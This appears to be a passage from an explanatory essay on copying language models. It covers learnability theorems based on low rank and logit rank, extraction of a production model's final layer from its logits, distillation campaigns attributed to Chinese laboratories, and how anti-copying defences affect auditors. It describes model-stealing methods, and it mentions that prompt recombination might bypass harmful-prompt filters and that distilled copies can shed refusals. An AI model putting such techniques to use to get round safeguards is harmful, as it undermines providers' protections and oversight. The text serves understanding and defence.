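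Liu and Moitra instead choose the nearest distribution by KL divergence. For a convex set of distributions, this projection never increases the KL divergence from any distribution in the set to the estimate, so building the copy doesn't require knowing which distribution is the true one.

In the two-state example, suppose errors have led to an estimated next-symbol distribution of 0.5 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.3 for the end, which no mixture of q0 and q1 can produce. The nearest mixture by KL divergence is 62% q0 and 38% q1, with probabilities of 0.462, 0.224 and 0.315. The projection reduces the divergence from 0.041 to 0.037 if the true state is q0, and from 0.097 to 0.094 if it is q1.

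Approximations still introduce a small error at each step, but these errors add up instead of multiplying. However, the copy has to solve an optimisation problem for every symbol, so it is no longer an ordinary automaton.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone can copy a deployed model with a practical number of queries. If the number of queries grew with the cube of the alphabet size, for example, a model with 50,000 tokens would require about 10¹⁴ queries. It is also doubtful that real language models have low rank in this sense, because they often repeat earlier text. A model that writes 20 random bits and then repeats them has a rank of about a million, because each of the 2²⁰ possible histories has a different continuation.

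### Low rank in the logits

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look for simple structure in the logits, the scores from which a network computes its probabilities. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to 1, so a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. They choose the constant so that the logits average zero. In state q0 of the two-state example, the logits are then 0.48 for a, −0.04 for b and −0.44 for the end.

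A logit matrix has a row for each history and a column for each pair of a continuation and a token. Each entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the continuation. A model has logit rank d if no such matrix has a rank above d. Unlike a matrix of next-token logits, a logit matrix also shows how a history affects tokens much later in the text.

The model that repeats 20 random bits has a low logit rank if it makes occasional mistakes, which keep all its logits finite. A logit rank of about 20 is enough because each bit of the history affects the logits at only one later position. The coin model has rank 2, but its logit rank is infinite if its strings can be of any length. So neither low rank nor low logit rank implies the other.

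For strings of fixed length, models with logit rank d are equivalent to a type of recurrent network called an input-switched affine network (ISAN). An ISAN stores d numbers and, at each step, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the current token and, in this version, the position. A WFA updates its state weights the same way, but an ISAN uses a softmax to turn its numbers into next-token probabilities.

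Golowich and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo, Llama and Gemma, as well as Mamba, which is not a transformer. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations from text collections and kept 50 likely tokens for each continuation. If the singular values of the logit matrix decrease in proportion to i^(−α), where i is their position in the list, then a fixed rank gives the same relative accuracy for any matrix size when α is above 1/2, but the rank needed for that accuracy grows with the matrix when α is below 1/2.

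For most of the matrices, α was slightly above 1/2. It was 0.536 for OLMo-7B, compared with 0.374 for a smaller OLMo model before training. The pattern was nearly the same in smaller parts of the matrices, which suggests it would continue in larger ones. But with an exponent this close to 1/2, accuracy improves very slowly as the rank increases. In an extremely large matrix with α = 0.536, halving the root-mean-square error would require about 230 million times the rank. These results support a rough low-rank approximation, but not one that is both small and accurate.

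The researchers also used the low-rank structure to generate text from one prompt by querying the model on others. They expressed the target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts and applied the same weights to the logits at each step. They generated 250 continuations of 15 tokens from OLMo-1B this way. The results were closer to the model's own distribution than those of an earlier training checkpoint, even when the other prompts were nonsense.

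Golowich and colleagues suggest that this could bypass filters that block harmful prompts. So far, finding the weights has required querying the model on the target prompt itself. They expect that another, perhaps weaker, model could supply the weights, but leave this for future work.

### What a learner can guarantee from logits

Golowich and colleagues prove that a learner with access to logits can build an accurate copy of an ISAN with exact logit rank d. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, the alphabet size, the length and the inverse of the permitted error. Samples alone would not be enough for efficient learning, because even models with logit rank 2 can express noisy parity.

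*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the result to models whose logit rank is only approximately low. The learner selects basis histories and a set of continuations for testing them. It then samples more text and looks for continuations on which the copy's logits are wrong. It adds each one it finds to the set, much as L* adds a column after a counterexample. Each added continuation covers a direction that the earlier ones didn't, which can happen only about d times per position.

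The new algorithm solves a linear program instead of using Liu and Moitra's KL projection, because with logits the projection's optimisation problem is no longer convex. At each step, the algorithm recalculates the coefficients for all positions so far and keeps each between −2 and 2, which prevents exponential growth.

Golowich and colleagues call this the first end-to-end learning guarantee for a plausible approximation of modern language models. But it requires the average logit error to fall with the rank d as 1/d^C, for some sufficiently large constant C. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, they found that the error fell as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem therefore doesn't yet guarantee an accurate copy of the models they measured.

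They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable text, including "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". This text shows that the method can produce simple language, but not how closely the copy matches the original.

### Recovering part of a production model

The final layer of a language model has a related weakness, which researchers exploited in 2024. This layer multiplies an internal vector of d numbers by a matrix with one row per token. All next-token logit vectors therefore lie in a d-dimensional space, even if the vocabulary is much larger. An outsider with enough complete logit vectors can find d, the model's width, by calculating their rank. The same vectors determine the final matrix, except for changes that the preceding layer could cancel out.

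In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final matrices of two OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for less than $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the width and estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which compute the internal vector. In Olmo 3 8B, for example, the final matrix has 100,352 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 5% of the model's eight billion parameters.

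Also in 2024, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta showed in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that customers can use the same structure to identify a model and detect some kinds of updates. They argued that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers. The more effective protections would either restrict things customers are allowed to do, such as adjusting the probabilities of particular tokens, or require expensive changes to the model's architecture.

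Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that access to token probabilities is increasingly rare, presumably because of such attacks. They show that an outsider can still approximately recover the final matrix from a complete ranking of the vocabulary by probability, even without the probabilities themselves. A sufficiently short list of the top tokens prevents this.

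*What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the 20 highest logits can be used to predict, with better than chance accuracy, attributes that the query did not ask about. This is a privacy problem rather than a way to copy the whole model, but it means that withholding most of the logits doesn't remove all the sensitive information.

### Copying by distillation

Companies that have accused competitors of large-scale copying describe distillation, in which a copyist collects a model's answers and uses them to train a neural network rather than an automaton. Owners use the same technique to compress their own models. It doesn't require logits and gives no bound on total variation. The copy only needs useful abilities, such as writing code, and it can perform well even if its probabilities differ from the original's.

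The size of the alphabet helps to explain why people who copy language models train networks. L* has to query every token after every state prefix, whereas a network shares parameters across prompts and so can generalise from a smaller number of long answers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using its Claude models in this way. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to them, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate training method, but objected that the laboratories had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions to acquire abilities faster and more cheaply than they could develop them.

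OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter dated 12 February to a US congressional committee. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described a shift from extracting written reasoning to more elaborate processes that combined synthetic data, data cleaning and training on preferences. OpenAI also wrote that Chinese companies were using third-party routers to get round access restrictions.

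Anthropic later named seven laboratories, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hacker News. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, about nine times the total for the three laboratories in February. The summary also describes stolen payment cards and transcripts bought from resellers.

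The US government endorsed the accusations in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

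*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI development. Critics point out that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. The article also cites a claim in the South China Morning Post that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

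The accusations are hard for outsiders to check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and reports from industry partners. This evidence can help show who sent the queries, but measuring how much the answers improved the resulting models would require information about their training.

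Anthropic also warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because whoever makes the copy chooses which answers to train on and can leave out refusals. How dangerous a copy becomes depends on which abilities it acquires, which we can't tell from the number of exchanges.

### What defences cost an outside verifier

Copying a model takes more queries when the provider hides probabilities, but it is still possible. A provider that returns probabilities reveals a whole next-token distribution in one answer. Without them, a copier has to estimate probabilities from samples, and the earlier calculation used 25 million coin tosses to estimate just one. Liu and Moitra's theorem shows that samples are still enough, in principle, to copy a low-rank model. Distillation can also use ordinary text, so hiding probabilities mainly protects the final layer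 and makes precise copying harder.

An auditor loses the same information. BEAVER and LLMChecker both need next-token probabilities, so an auditor who sees only text has to rely on sampling.

Adding noise to the logits also affects both attackers and auditors. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits to hide the model's width, while keeping the changes small enough for the model to remain useful. Small random changes can make every singular value non-zero, so the exact rank no longer reveals the width. But if the singular values still drop sharply after the first d, an attacker can find the width anyway. Larger changes hide the width better but distort the probabilities that an auditor wants to measure.

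Query limits usually hinder a copyist more than an auditor. The earlier check of the 10% limit on bb took 10,000 samples, less than 0.1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure. But an auditor may need as many queries as a copyist to check rare behaviour. The 86 million samples needed for a one-in-a-million pattern are more than five times the number of exchanges in that disclosure.

Per-account limits are also easy to evade. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 would have had little effect if the queries were spread evenly. Providers therefore look for coordinated activity across accounts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's measures include analysing traffic, detecting attempts to extract written reasoning, and verifying educational, research and start-up accounts more strictly.

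An auditor's queries may also look suspicious because they can be numerous, repetitive and focused on one ability. Stricter verification of research accounts could delay people trying to check a provider's claims. Detection also misses anyone who copies a model without querying it themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

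A provider can help an auditor check which model it serves without giving much away to someone trying to copy the model. Finlayson and colleagues show that rankings of the most likely tokens can identify a model, because a final layer can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. For example, with seven tokens and a width of three, a random matrix allowed 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings. An auditor with candidate weights can check whether they allow the rankings that the provider's interface returns.

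Constructing different weights that allow the same rankings is NP-hard. Even small weight changes can alter the signature. After one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, a small model could no longer produce any of the complete rankings in the test. Finlayson and colleagues find that a list can be long enough to identify a model but too short to reveal its final layer. However, distinguishing Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version in one test required the top 2,481 tokens, far more than the top 20 in the privacy study. The signature can identify the model that produced an output, but it doesn't show whether that model is safe.

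To check a model's behaviour, an auditor still needs many of its answers, and preferably their probabilities. A provider can give these to approved auditors and withhold them from everyone else. The audit then depends on the provider's permission, which is a weakness if the audit is meant to test the provider's claims.
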